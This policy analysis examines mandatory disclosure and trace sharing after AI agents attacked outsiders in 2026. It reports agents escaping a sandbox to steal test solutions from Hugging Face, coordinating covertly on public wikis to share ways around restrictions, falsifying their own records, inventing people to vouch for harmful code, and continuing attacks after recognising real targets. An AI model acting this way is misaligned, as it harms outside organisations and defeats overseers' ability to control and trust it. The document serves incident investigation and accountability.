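# Mandatory disclosure and trace sharing when AI agents carry out cyberattacks

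## What is being proposed, and what prompted it?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal on its own. In 2026, agents run by the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the companies' work. No general rule required either company to disclose the break-ins. Two new duties are now under discussion. Mandatory disclosure would require a company to reveal when its agent attacks somebody. Trace sharing would require it to hand over the step-by-step record of what the agent did, called a trace. Much of the debate stems from the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

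### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform from which developers download AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an intruder had entered part of its production infrastructure, the machines that run its live service. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys). The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents these were or which model powered them. It thought the model could be either a commercial one whose user had bypassed its safeguards or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run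 without supervision.

Both guesses were wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and on a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could exploit software flaws, using a test called ExploitGym. It had lowered their usual refusals of such work to see their full ability, and had put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and described dangerous actions "that no human directed".

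Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July but, despite having a great deal of evidence, did not know who was responsible until OpenAI told it on 20 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later forensic timeline, in which investigators recovered about 17,600 actions dated from 9 to 13 July. They matched logs that the agent had left on an outside machine with Hugging Face's own records. This gave an unusually full picture of what the intruder did, but on 16 July the evidence did not show who had started the agents, or why.

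OpenAI held half of the evidence about the attack on Hugging Face without knowing it. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. On 17 July, after reading the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and called Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the attack. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) picks out this exchange as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline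 of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The two companies solved the case by comparing records a week after the intrusion had ended, and they did so because an alert about something else had prompted a call. A duty to disclose would not have removed that delay by itself, since a company can disclose only what it has noticed.

### What Delangue asked for

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, took his case first to OpenAI, whose executives he met in San Francisco. He set out his requests on X on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The post, quoted in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, asked OpenAI to release the traces of the "rogue" agents so that "the entire research community" could study them, and to commit computing power worth $100 million to help Hugging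 Face's users build cyber defences. The day before, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was also pressing the company for a much fuller account.

OpenAI had accepted neither request by 27 July, when Constantin (2026) wrote *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Jacobs points out in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that releasing the traces would probably expose how OpenAI's systems behave with their safeguards loosened, and might set a standard for the next company in the same position. OpenAI took a middle course, publishing its technical report with short excerpts from the agents' reasoning and messages, and giving two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to a much larger body of records.

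On 2 August, Delangue broadened his request to one company into a proposal for all of them. He said on the CBS programme *Face the Nation* that disclosure of cyberattacks by agents should be mandatory, and that outsiders should be able to see the agents' traces, which he defined as "what the engineers asked the agents, and then what steps the agents took" (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026).

His main reason was that disclosure would help others understand such attacks and build defences. A trace lets a reader tell whether a human, the surrounding system or the AI model made the mistake, which he said should shape both regulation and company practice. He also argued that cyberattacks must remain illegal when agents carry them out, because otherwise everyone will face them all the time while the companies that make the agents are not held accountable. Finally, he argued for open models, because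 Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the material, and had then used an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and this argument is separate from the others because one can accept a disclosure rule without accepting any claim about how companies should release their models.

Delangue did not say which events companies would have to disclose, how soon they would have to do so, or whether the traces should go to everyone or only to chosen investigators. When the interviewer, Margaret Brennan, asked whether he wanted a requirement that all companies admit to such events, he answered "More transparency" and went on to talk about the traces. The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* compares his proposal with data breach notification laws, which make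 companies admit when personal records leak. It also mentions a more specific bill that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas congressman, had proposed in June, which would require companies to report breaches to the US Commerce Department within seven days.

Jacobs notes that some security researchers doubt the July breach was anything new and attribute it to human error in setting up the test environment. If they are right, the case for an industry-wide response is weaker, though more so for the $100 million than for disclosure. Outsiders could not judge in July whether the cause was a careless set-up or an unusually capable agent, because OpenAI held the records that would settle the question. The account OpenAI gave in August partly supports both explanations. It said that agents had found previously unknown flaws, and that staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier without understanding them.

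### Who is who, and who holds the record

An invented case, much smaller than the July breach, can illustrate the terms. A furniture wholesaler wants to track its suppliers' prices. It rents a language model from an AI company, and its staff write a short program that connects the model to a web browser and a spreadsheet. Every morning the program gives the model the same instruction: find today's price for oak boards at these ten suppliers. One morning a supplier's price page is down. The agent finds a staff password in a document that the supplier left online by mistake. Although nobody asked it to log in anywhere, it logs in to the supplier's order system, reads the prices that other customers pay, and completes the spreadsheet.

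The agent is the model with its browser and spreadsheet. The harness is the short program that passes the model instructions and runs its tool calls. It can also keep a record, called the trace, of the morning's instruction, whatever the model wrote, the pages it opened and what came back. Many models write out their working before they act, and this part of the record is called the reasoning trace. It would include a line such as "the page is down, but this password may still be valid." The developer is the AI company that trained the model. The operator is the wholesaler, which runs the agent and sets its task, and the affected party is the supplier.

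The next day, the supplier is the party least able to find out what happened, though it has the most reason to ask. It has a log entry showing that somebody signed in with a valid password, and may never look at it. The wholesaler has a complete spreadsheet, and a trace on its disk that no one has a reason to open. The developer may hold a copy of the text that passed through its service, depending on what it keeps, but it would hold nothing if the wholesaler had run an open-weight model on its own computer.

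OpenAI was both developer and operator in the July case, having trained the model, set the task and run the harness. This made the case simpler than many later ones are likely to be.

### Notice, report and trace

Delangue's "disclosure" covers several acts that a law could require separately. They differ in who receives the information and why they need it.

Notifying the affected party is the most urgent step. The wholesaler would tell the supplier that its agent had got into the order system on Tuesday, and which password it had used. The notice takes a few lines, and it is useful only if it comes soon. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July, after Hugging Face had already found and expelled the intruder. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests,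 and that it was notifying the owners of those services. Notice may have mattered more to some lesser-known parties, because not every account holder has a security team that would have spotted the intrusion.

Regulators, the police and other public bodies want reports so they can compare incidents, warn others and decide whether to investigate. They can wait a little longer than victims, who may need to change passwords, but they need more detail. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an essay by Arnold and Llerena (2026) from the Institute for Law & AI, lists questions that nobody outside OpenAI could answer in July: how the company detected the breach, how long that took, whether it had seen similar incidents before, how quickly it alerted those affected, and on what conditions it would restart testing. Where a full report would get in the way of containing an incident,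 Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough account once the event is over. They add that reports do little good if they stay in an agency without the power or expertise to act on them.

In July, the victim reported the attack to the authorities. Delangue described this on CBS as something like a mandatory disclosure, and a law firm's note on Mondaq says that UK and EU data protection law requires a breached organisation to notify its regulator whether or not a human was behind the attack. The proposals would put a duty to disclose on the company whose agent broke in. Whether any existing law already did so in this case is open to argument. Arnold and Llerena think the American state laws arguably did not, while the Mondaq note cites a reporting duty for developers in the EU's AI Act.

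Sharing the trace means handing over the record itself. According to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, a company's own report can explain what the company believes happened, but traces would show more directly how the models interpreted their assignment and changed tactics. Arnold and Llerena also pass on a question from the researcher Stephen Casper about what prompts and incentives the agents had, and whether these pushed them towards what they did. A summary can answer that question, but readers need the record to check the answer.

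The record is also far more sensitive than a notice. A trace of the July runs would contain techniques that work against real systems and credentials that belonged to Hugging Face and others, so who receives it matters more than it does for the other two duties. Delangue wanted the whole research community to have the traces. OpenAI chose who could read them, giving the outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, according to Redwood Research. METR (2026) lists three stays on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August.

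None of these duties makes the others unnecessary. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were already using an internal server in unintended ways, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. That decision is central to whether a human, a system or a model was at fault. A good report would include it, but a trace as Delangue defines one would not, because the people who made the decision were neither instructing the agents nor acting on their behalf.

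### Uninstructed attacks and misuse

OpenAI's agents had instructions to attack the practice targets in their sandbox, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The breach was therefore an uninstructed attack, meaning an intrusion that no operator or adversary ordered. In human-directed misuse, a person picks the victim and sends the agent. OpenAI expects plenty of that as well, and warns that criminals and other hostile groups will adopt collectives of agents like the one that escaped its tests. The two kinds of attack may look the same to the victim, but the evidence for each is in different places.

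After an uninstructed attack, the operator is likely to be an ordinary business or laboratory that can be located, can obey a reporting rule, and may well hold a complete trace. It may also have strong reasons to keep quiet or, like the wholesaler, not know that anything happened. A reporting rule for such operators will therefore achieve little unless they also keep traces and have some way to notice when an agent misbehaves.

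In a case of misuse, the operator is the attacker and will not report the attack. If the operator rents the model from a developer, that developer may hold the operator's instructions and the model's replies. The developer is then the only party besides the victim to which a disclosure law can usefully apply. If the operator runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no law-abiding party holds a trace, and investigators must rely on the evidence the agent left behind. That evidence can be extensive: Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions.

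Criminal law also treats the two kinds of attack differently. The Mondaq note explains that the basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that the access is unauthorised. Someone who sends an agent against a chosen victim fits that description. Such a person is much harder to find when the agent picks the target itself, and no court has yet tested the point. Civil claims look more promising because familiar principles of negligence cover who deployed the agent and with what safeguards. But a claimant must first know whom to sue, and Hugging Face could not have named a defendant before 20 July.

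That makes it awkward to write a rule for only one kind of attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face considered two possibilities, both involving an outsider who had chosen to attack it. If a law had covered only attacks that nobody had told an AI agent to carry out, no one at either company could have said that week that it applied.

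## How have attacks by AI agents come to light so far?

Hugging Face caught its intruder without help and announced the attack five days before OpenAI did. But in most of the incidents that became public in 2025 and 2026, the victim had noticed nothing, or had noticed something odd without knowing whose AI agent was behind it.

Four dates matter in each case: when the agent acted, when its operator or developer noticed, when somebody told the affected party, and when the public found out. How quickly a company notices depends on how closely it watches its agents. What happens after that depends on the company's decisions, which a reporting rule can change most directly.

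In the table, "day 54" means 54 days after the event. The events in the last two rows were not intrusions and appear only to show the delays.

| Case | Event | Operator or developer noticed | Affected party told | Made public | First to speak publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign (misuse) | 2025, by mid-September | Mid-September | Over the next ten days | 13 November, about two months after detection | Anthropic |
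| Anthropic's tests, three organisations | 2026, from April | 24 July (day 85 to 114) | 27 July, two of three reached (day 88 to 117) | 30 July (day 91 to 120) | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | No date given | No date given | About four months later | Not stated |
| German wiki | 24 May | Weeks before 4 September, according to unnamed sources | No notice reported | 4 September (day 103) | Outside researchers and Reuters |
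| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August (day 54) | 10 September (day 83) | 24 September (day 97) | Australia's prime minister |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25 to 28 July | 28 July (day 3) | GitHub, before 4 August | 4 August (day 10) | The institute |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September (day 72) | Early October | October | Anthropic |
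| US visa forms | May and August | No date given | No date given | October | Anthropic |

Press reports usually put the Medicare delay at 84 days, counting from 18 June, the American date of the break-in, to 10 September, the Australian date of the notice. The gap is 83 days if both dates use the same country's calendar. The table gives a range for Anthropic's earliest incidents because the company dated them only to April.

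### The GTG-1002 report

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. The users were a hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group had directed the agent at about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, closed accounts as it found them, and alerted victims and the authorities. It published a report on 13 November. Only the developer or a victim could have made the campaign public, as in any case of misuse.

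Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report gave defenders almost nothing they could use. It listed no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which public reports on hacking groups usually include so that other organisations can look for them in their own logs. Critics also doubted the report's main claim, that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, because nobody outside the company could check it.

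The complaint about indicators has some merit, but less than it might seem. According to Anthropic, the attackers relied mostly on common testing tools, which leave few distinctive marks, and it had directly contacted the organisations that most urgently needed details. The doubt about the 80 to 90 per cent figure is harder to answer, but Anthropic could have settled it by letting an outsider read some of the traces.

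Anthropic has continued to publish reports on misuse. One from September 2026 covers cases that its researchers found between December 2025 and August 2026, including some involving spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups. In a passage quoted by the radio station WDBO, the company said it had "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". However, gathering cases into a periodic report delays their publication. Anthropic would have published a case from December about nine months later, even if it warned the victims sooner.

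### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI set an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", but the delay before the breach came to light became a bigger political problem than the damage.

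Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing "billions" of past training and test runs. It wrote to Services Australia 29 days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws largely on the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI has since said that it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but has accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

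The finished notice was a five-paragraph email that named an affected page, outlined what the model had been able to reach, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI may have needed time to be confident that no patient data was involved, but its team presumably knew which service the agent had entered as soon as it logged the case. Sending a short warning in August, with the rest to follow, would have taken little effort.

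The Australian side lost time too. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for public reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They found the message after almost 36 hours, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the national cyber agency the same day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

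The messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced it first, on the morning of 24 September in Australia (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and objected to how it had sent the notice (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). A rule that sets a deadline without naming a recipient would not solve the inbox problem.

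### Anthropic's tests and the AI Security Institute

Anthropic disclosed its incidents much faster once it had found them. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, it began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which occurred in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified the affected organisations the following Monday and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) three days later.

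Anthropic's models were doing an exercise that required breaking into a practice target. They had been told that the machines had no internet connection, but the machines did have one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In the worst of the three incidents, the models took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a harmful software package that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems.

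When Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third. Without the review, these break-ins would probably have stayed unknown. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for describing in some detail what its models did, including one that kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. It withheld the victims' names and most of the transcripts to protect the victims, but promised a lightly redacted transcript of the software package incident within a week.

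The review also showed how long the company had missed the problem. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the tests in real time or reading the logs more thoroughly would have helped it find the problem sooner. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen odd activity before 23 July and whether anyone was responsible for reading the network logs. He had already asked in August about earlier sightings, but the company's reply did not address the question.

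The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had the shortest delay. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. The agents were attempting a cybersecurity challenge, and AISI had deliberately given them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they took action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code.

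AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing on 4 August, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had approached. AISI also released a 35-page technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons summarised. As an operator testing other companies' models, AISI had no product to protect. Its speed was still partly luck, because the alarm came from general security monitoring and AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran.

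### The German wiki

DseWiki is a quiet German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents working on web research tasks turned it into a message board, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Citing the researchers' findings, tbreak (2026) reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. The site's moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand.

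In late August, outsiders including Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen connected edits on public wikis to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). They had been searching the web for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour and found more than 15,000 edits. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and server logs showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees.

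Reuters published the story on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. According to the article, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said that it had disclosed relevant incidents and that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The next day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards and called for more transparency about such incidents.

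OpenAI argued in its defence that the episode resembled behaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. The second point was true. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* found that the White House's new framework for advanced models contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Even without a standard, Anthropic and AISI published within days.

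OpenAI had also told the European Commission about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when it received the report, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after journalists started asking about it.

It is also unclear whether the wiki incident counts as an attack. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. Posting on a page that anyone can edit is quite different from breaking into a database, yet the moderator lost tens of hours to the agents' activity. Investigators who spoke to Reuters agreed that the agents had used more than ten other sites in the same way, though their counts differed and Reuters could not verify every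 site. One was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008.

### Google, Meta and two errant forms

Much less is on record about Google and Meta. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga writes that Google's Gemini breached three companies in May and that Google took roughly four months to confirm it. He counts Meta among four companies that disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents between July and October, but gives no dates for Meta's cases. By his count, the four disclosed about 30 incidents, and the true number is probably over 80. About half the incidents affected somebody outside the company. He sells security services, and the higher figure is his own tally.

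Anthropic has also disclosed two incidents that involved no break-in, both after long delays. On 18 July one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed 72 days later and told the department in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police criticised the delay. In another test, a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, but the public did not learn of the May applications until about five months later.

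Victims can lose evidence during delays this long. Organisations typically keep access logs for 90 days, according to the TechRadar piece. The Medicare notice arrived on day 83, and Google's confirmation came well past day 90. For the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins, the notice came between day 88 and day 117. A victim who hears that late may have no way to check what the company tells it. A law firm's note on Mondaq advises businesses to test whether they could reconstruct an agent's actions from their own records, and to check which of those records would still exist after 90 days.

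### Manifold's ledger

The widest count so far comes from Manifold Security, a startup that sells software for detecting and responding to threats from AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps*, 2026). By 30 October it had gathered 59 publicly reported incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, in which an agent did something harmful that its operator did not intend. This definition covers escapes from test environments as well as attacks on outsiders, but excludes deliberate misuse such as the GTG-1002 campaign.

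Half of the disclosures came 70 days or more after the agent's first action, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24 per cent (about 14 incidents) fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent (about seven) named the exact model and version. Companies fully or partly omitted 92 per cent of what Manifold calls core details, such as the agent's standing instructions and reasoning settings.

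These figures need some care because Manifold has a commercial interest in making agents look dangerous and their makers look secretive. The sample is small and contains only incidents that somebody chose to make public. It may also understate the usual delay, because an incident from August 2026 that surfaces in 2027 is not in the ledger yet. The 70 days are counted from the agent's first action, so they combine the time a company took to notice the incident with the time it took to disclose it. Separate figures for these two periods would be more useful for judging a reporting rule.

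The finding about missing details is probably the more reliable one, since it matches the better-known cases, where even the fuller accounts left outsiders with basic questions. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", though he accepted that companies need some time to fix the weakness first.

### What companies disclosed without a rule

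Most of what is known about these attacks comes from voluntary disclosure. Anthropic chose to search its old tests, and neither of the victims it reached would have found out otherwise. OpenAI notified Australia late, but it too told an agency about a break-in the agency had missed. One disclosure has also led to others. OpenAI's July announcement of an attack prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI found the Medicare case when it searched its own past runs after that attack.

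But companies have varied widely in what they did once they knew. Anthropic told its victims within three days of finding the break-ins in its tests, while OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki case until reporters did. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. Companies that choose what to publish also attract suspicion when they publish. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the summer's disclosures were a stunt to show off the new models' power.

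The dates give a rough idea of what a disclosure deadline would have changed. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell Services Australia within three days of logging the break-in, the notice would have arrived by about day 57 instead of day 83. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in. It would have changed nothing in Anthropic's three cases, since the company met it for the two organisations it could reach. The Philadelphia police would have heard at most a few days sooner.

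The deadline would have mattered most for the wiki, which OpenAI had found but not announced. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents they have found and not announced. The wiki came to light only because a few researchers went looking for it, on a public site where the agents had left thousands of signed messages. When an agent enters a private system, the evidence is in logs that outsiders cannot search.

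## What does a trace contain, and what can it prove?

Delangue wanted traces to show whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI model had gone wrong, but no single file is enough to establish that. Different organisations hold different parts of the evidence about an agent's run. The trace itself covers only the first three rows of the table below, and investigators need the evidence in the other rows to check it.

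### The layers of evidence

| Layer | Usual holder | What it helps to establish | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and system prompt | Operator, and the developer if it rents out the model | Whether a person asked for the act or left a gap (human error) | How the model understood them |
| Reasoning trace | Developer; the operator may get all, some or none of it | Whether the model noticed a limit and crossed it (model behaviour) | Whether the written reasons were the real ones |
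| Tool calls and results | Operator | What the agent tried and what came back | Whether the results are genuine |
| Harness log | Operator | Settings, errors, restarts and time limits (system fault) | Why the model reacted to a fault as it did |
| Sandbox and network logs | Whoever runs the machines | What left the test environment, and which barrier failed (system fault) | The agent's purpose, and sometimes which agent it was |
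| Model version and checkpoint | Developer | Which model to test for the same behaviour | What happened on the day |
| The victim's server logs | Affected party | What reached the victim and what the intruder took | Who started the agent, and why |

A system prompt is standing text that a model receives before every task, such as a rule never to log in anywhere without permission. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, and two checkpoints of the same model can behave quite differently.

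Instructions can mislead, even though they look like the easiest layer of a trace to read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the July tasks told each agent to break into its practice target through one specified flaw and no other. A reader of those instructions would not guess that many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

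An agent may also receive instructions that its operator never wrote. OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal server. Some messages assigned work, and the agents may have treated these as instructions. A hostile outsider can also plant instructions on a web page that the agent will read. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, counts an action as instructed if the agent was following planted text. That text would appear among the tool results, so an investigator has to read those before blaming the model.

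Network logs are a useful check on the trace because the agent does not write them, but they often do not show which agent made a request. Many of OpenAI's test runs used the same login for the internal server, so a record of that login would not identify the agent. Only the developer has the checkpoint, so outsiders may be unable to test the model. About 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model, which Hugging Face could not have tested for itself.

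### Reading a trace

The furniture wholesaler's agent, which used a supplier's password to look up the price of oak boards, might have left a trace like this one. The times come from the wholesaler's computer.

| Step | Time | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:00:02 | Instruction: find today's price for oak boards at these ten suppliers |
| 2 | 06:03:10 | Tool call: open the seventh supplier's price page. Result: error, page unavailable |
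| 3 | 06:03:20 | Tool call: open a document found on the supplier's site. Result: staff notes containing a password |
| 4 | 06:03:41 | Reasoning: the page is down, but this password may still be valid; nobody mentioned logging in, but the spreadsheet needs a price |
| 5 | 06:03:48 | Tool call: sign in to the order system. Result: accepted |
| 6 | 06:04:05 | Tool call: open the customer price list. Result: one page of prices |
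| 7 | 06:04:30 | Tool call: save the price in the spreadsheet. Result: saved |

This trace suggests that the model was at fault, because the instruction was ordinary, the tools worked, and at step 4 the model noted that nobody had mentioned logging in but went ahead anyway.

The answer would change if the instruction on the first line had ended with "use any login you come across", because the mistake would then have been the wholesaler's staff's. It could also change if the wholesaler had set the browser to refuse password forms and the harness log showed that this setting had failed to load that morning. The investigator would then have found a system fault, but would still need to explain the model's decision at step 4. The wholesaler might also argue that the supplier caused the trouble by leaving a password online. That is a fair criticism of the supplier's security, but it does not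 explain why the agent used the password.

The next test uses the supplier's server log. Its clock may not match the wholesaler's, so the investigator first looks for events that both sides recorded.

| Event | Wholesaler's trace | Supplier's log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price page requested, error returned | 06:03:10 | 06:03:52 | 42 seconds |
| Staff document opened | 06:03:20 | 06:04:02 | 42 seconds |
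| Sign-in with staff password | 06:03:48 | 06:04:31 | 43 seconds |
| Customer prices opened | 06:04:05 | 06:04:47 | 42 seconds |
| Customer prices opened again | No entry | 06:19:40 | None to compare |

The steady gap of 42 or 43 seconds means that the two clocks differ by that much and that the first four rows very probably describe one visit. An irregular gap would suggest that somebody had altered a record or that the investigator had mixed up two visitors. The first row also confirms that the page was down, which rules out a fault in the wholesaler's browser.

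The last row casts doubt on any claim that the agent looked once and left, because either the trace is incomplete or somebody else used the password a quarter of an hour later. The wholesaler could not have learned of the second visit from its own trace, and the supplier could not have known from its own log that the first visitor was an AI agent.

In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face first connected their records by matching credentials, and the times later agreed as well. Hugging Face reported that it had shut the intruder out on 13 July, and the agents' transcripts show them losing access at that point. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so the investigators had to estimate when each action took place from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested this method on about 139,000 known times and found a typical error of 12 seconds, but the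 worst estimate was about nine hours out.

### What the outside investigators saw

The July breach has been the main test of trace sharing so far. On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page joint report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote the joint report after six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

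OpenAI agreed to seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they worked together or hid anything. It limited the period under review to 26 June–13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They could ask for data and interview staff, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model behind most of the attack.

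OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. During their second stay, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to identify who had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face to agents whose transcripts they had. OpenAI later searched in more detail and traced six. It also repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts it had supplied contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

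OpenAI then ran a much simpler search, for any agent in those tests that had used the main message board, and invited the investigators back to read the results. The new set brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. They estimated that the set contained a little over 90 per cent of what the agents had done on the board. They also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

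OpenAI deserves credit for inviting Wijk and colleagues back, and they call its cooperation an excellent precedent. But if the investigation had ended after the planned two days, it would have drawn on less than a third of the relevant activity, missed the falsified records, and relied on OpenAI's judgement of what was relevant. The sampling test takes little effort, and any outsider who receives a selection of traces could ask to run it.

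### The reading load

The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board during the period under study. At one minute each, reading them would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks for one person. Three people working twelve-hour days for six days would have about 11 seconds per item.

The transcripts are far longer. Many ran to several million tokens, each a word or part of a word. If the average were only one million tokens, the 1,300 transcripts would contain almost a billion words, and a full-time reader at 250 words a minute would need about 35 years to read them.

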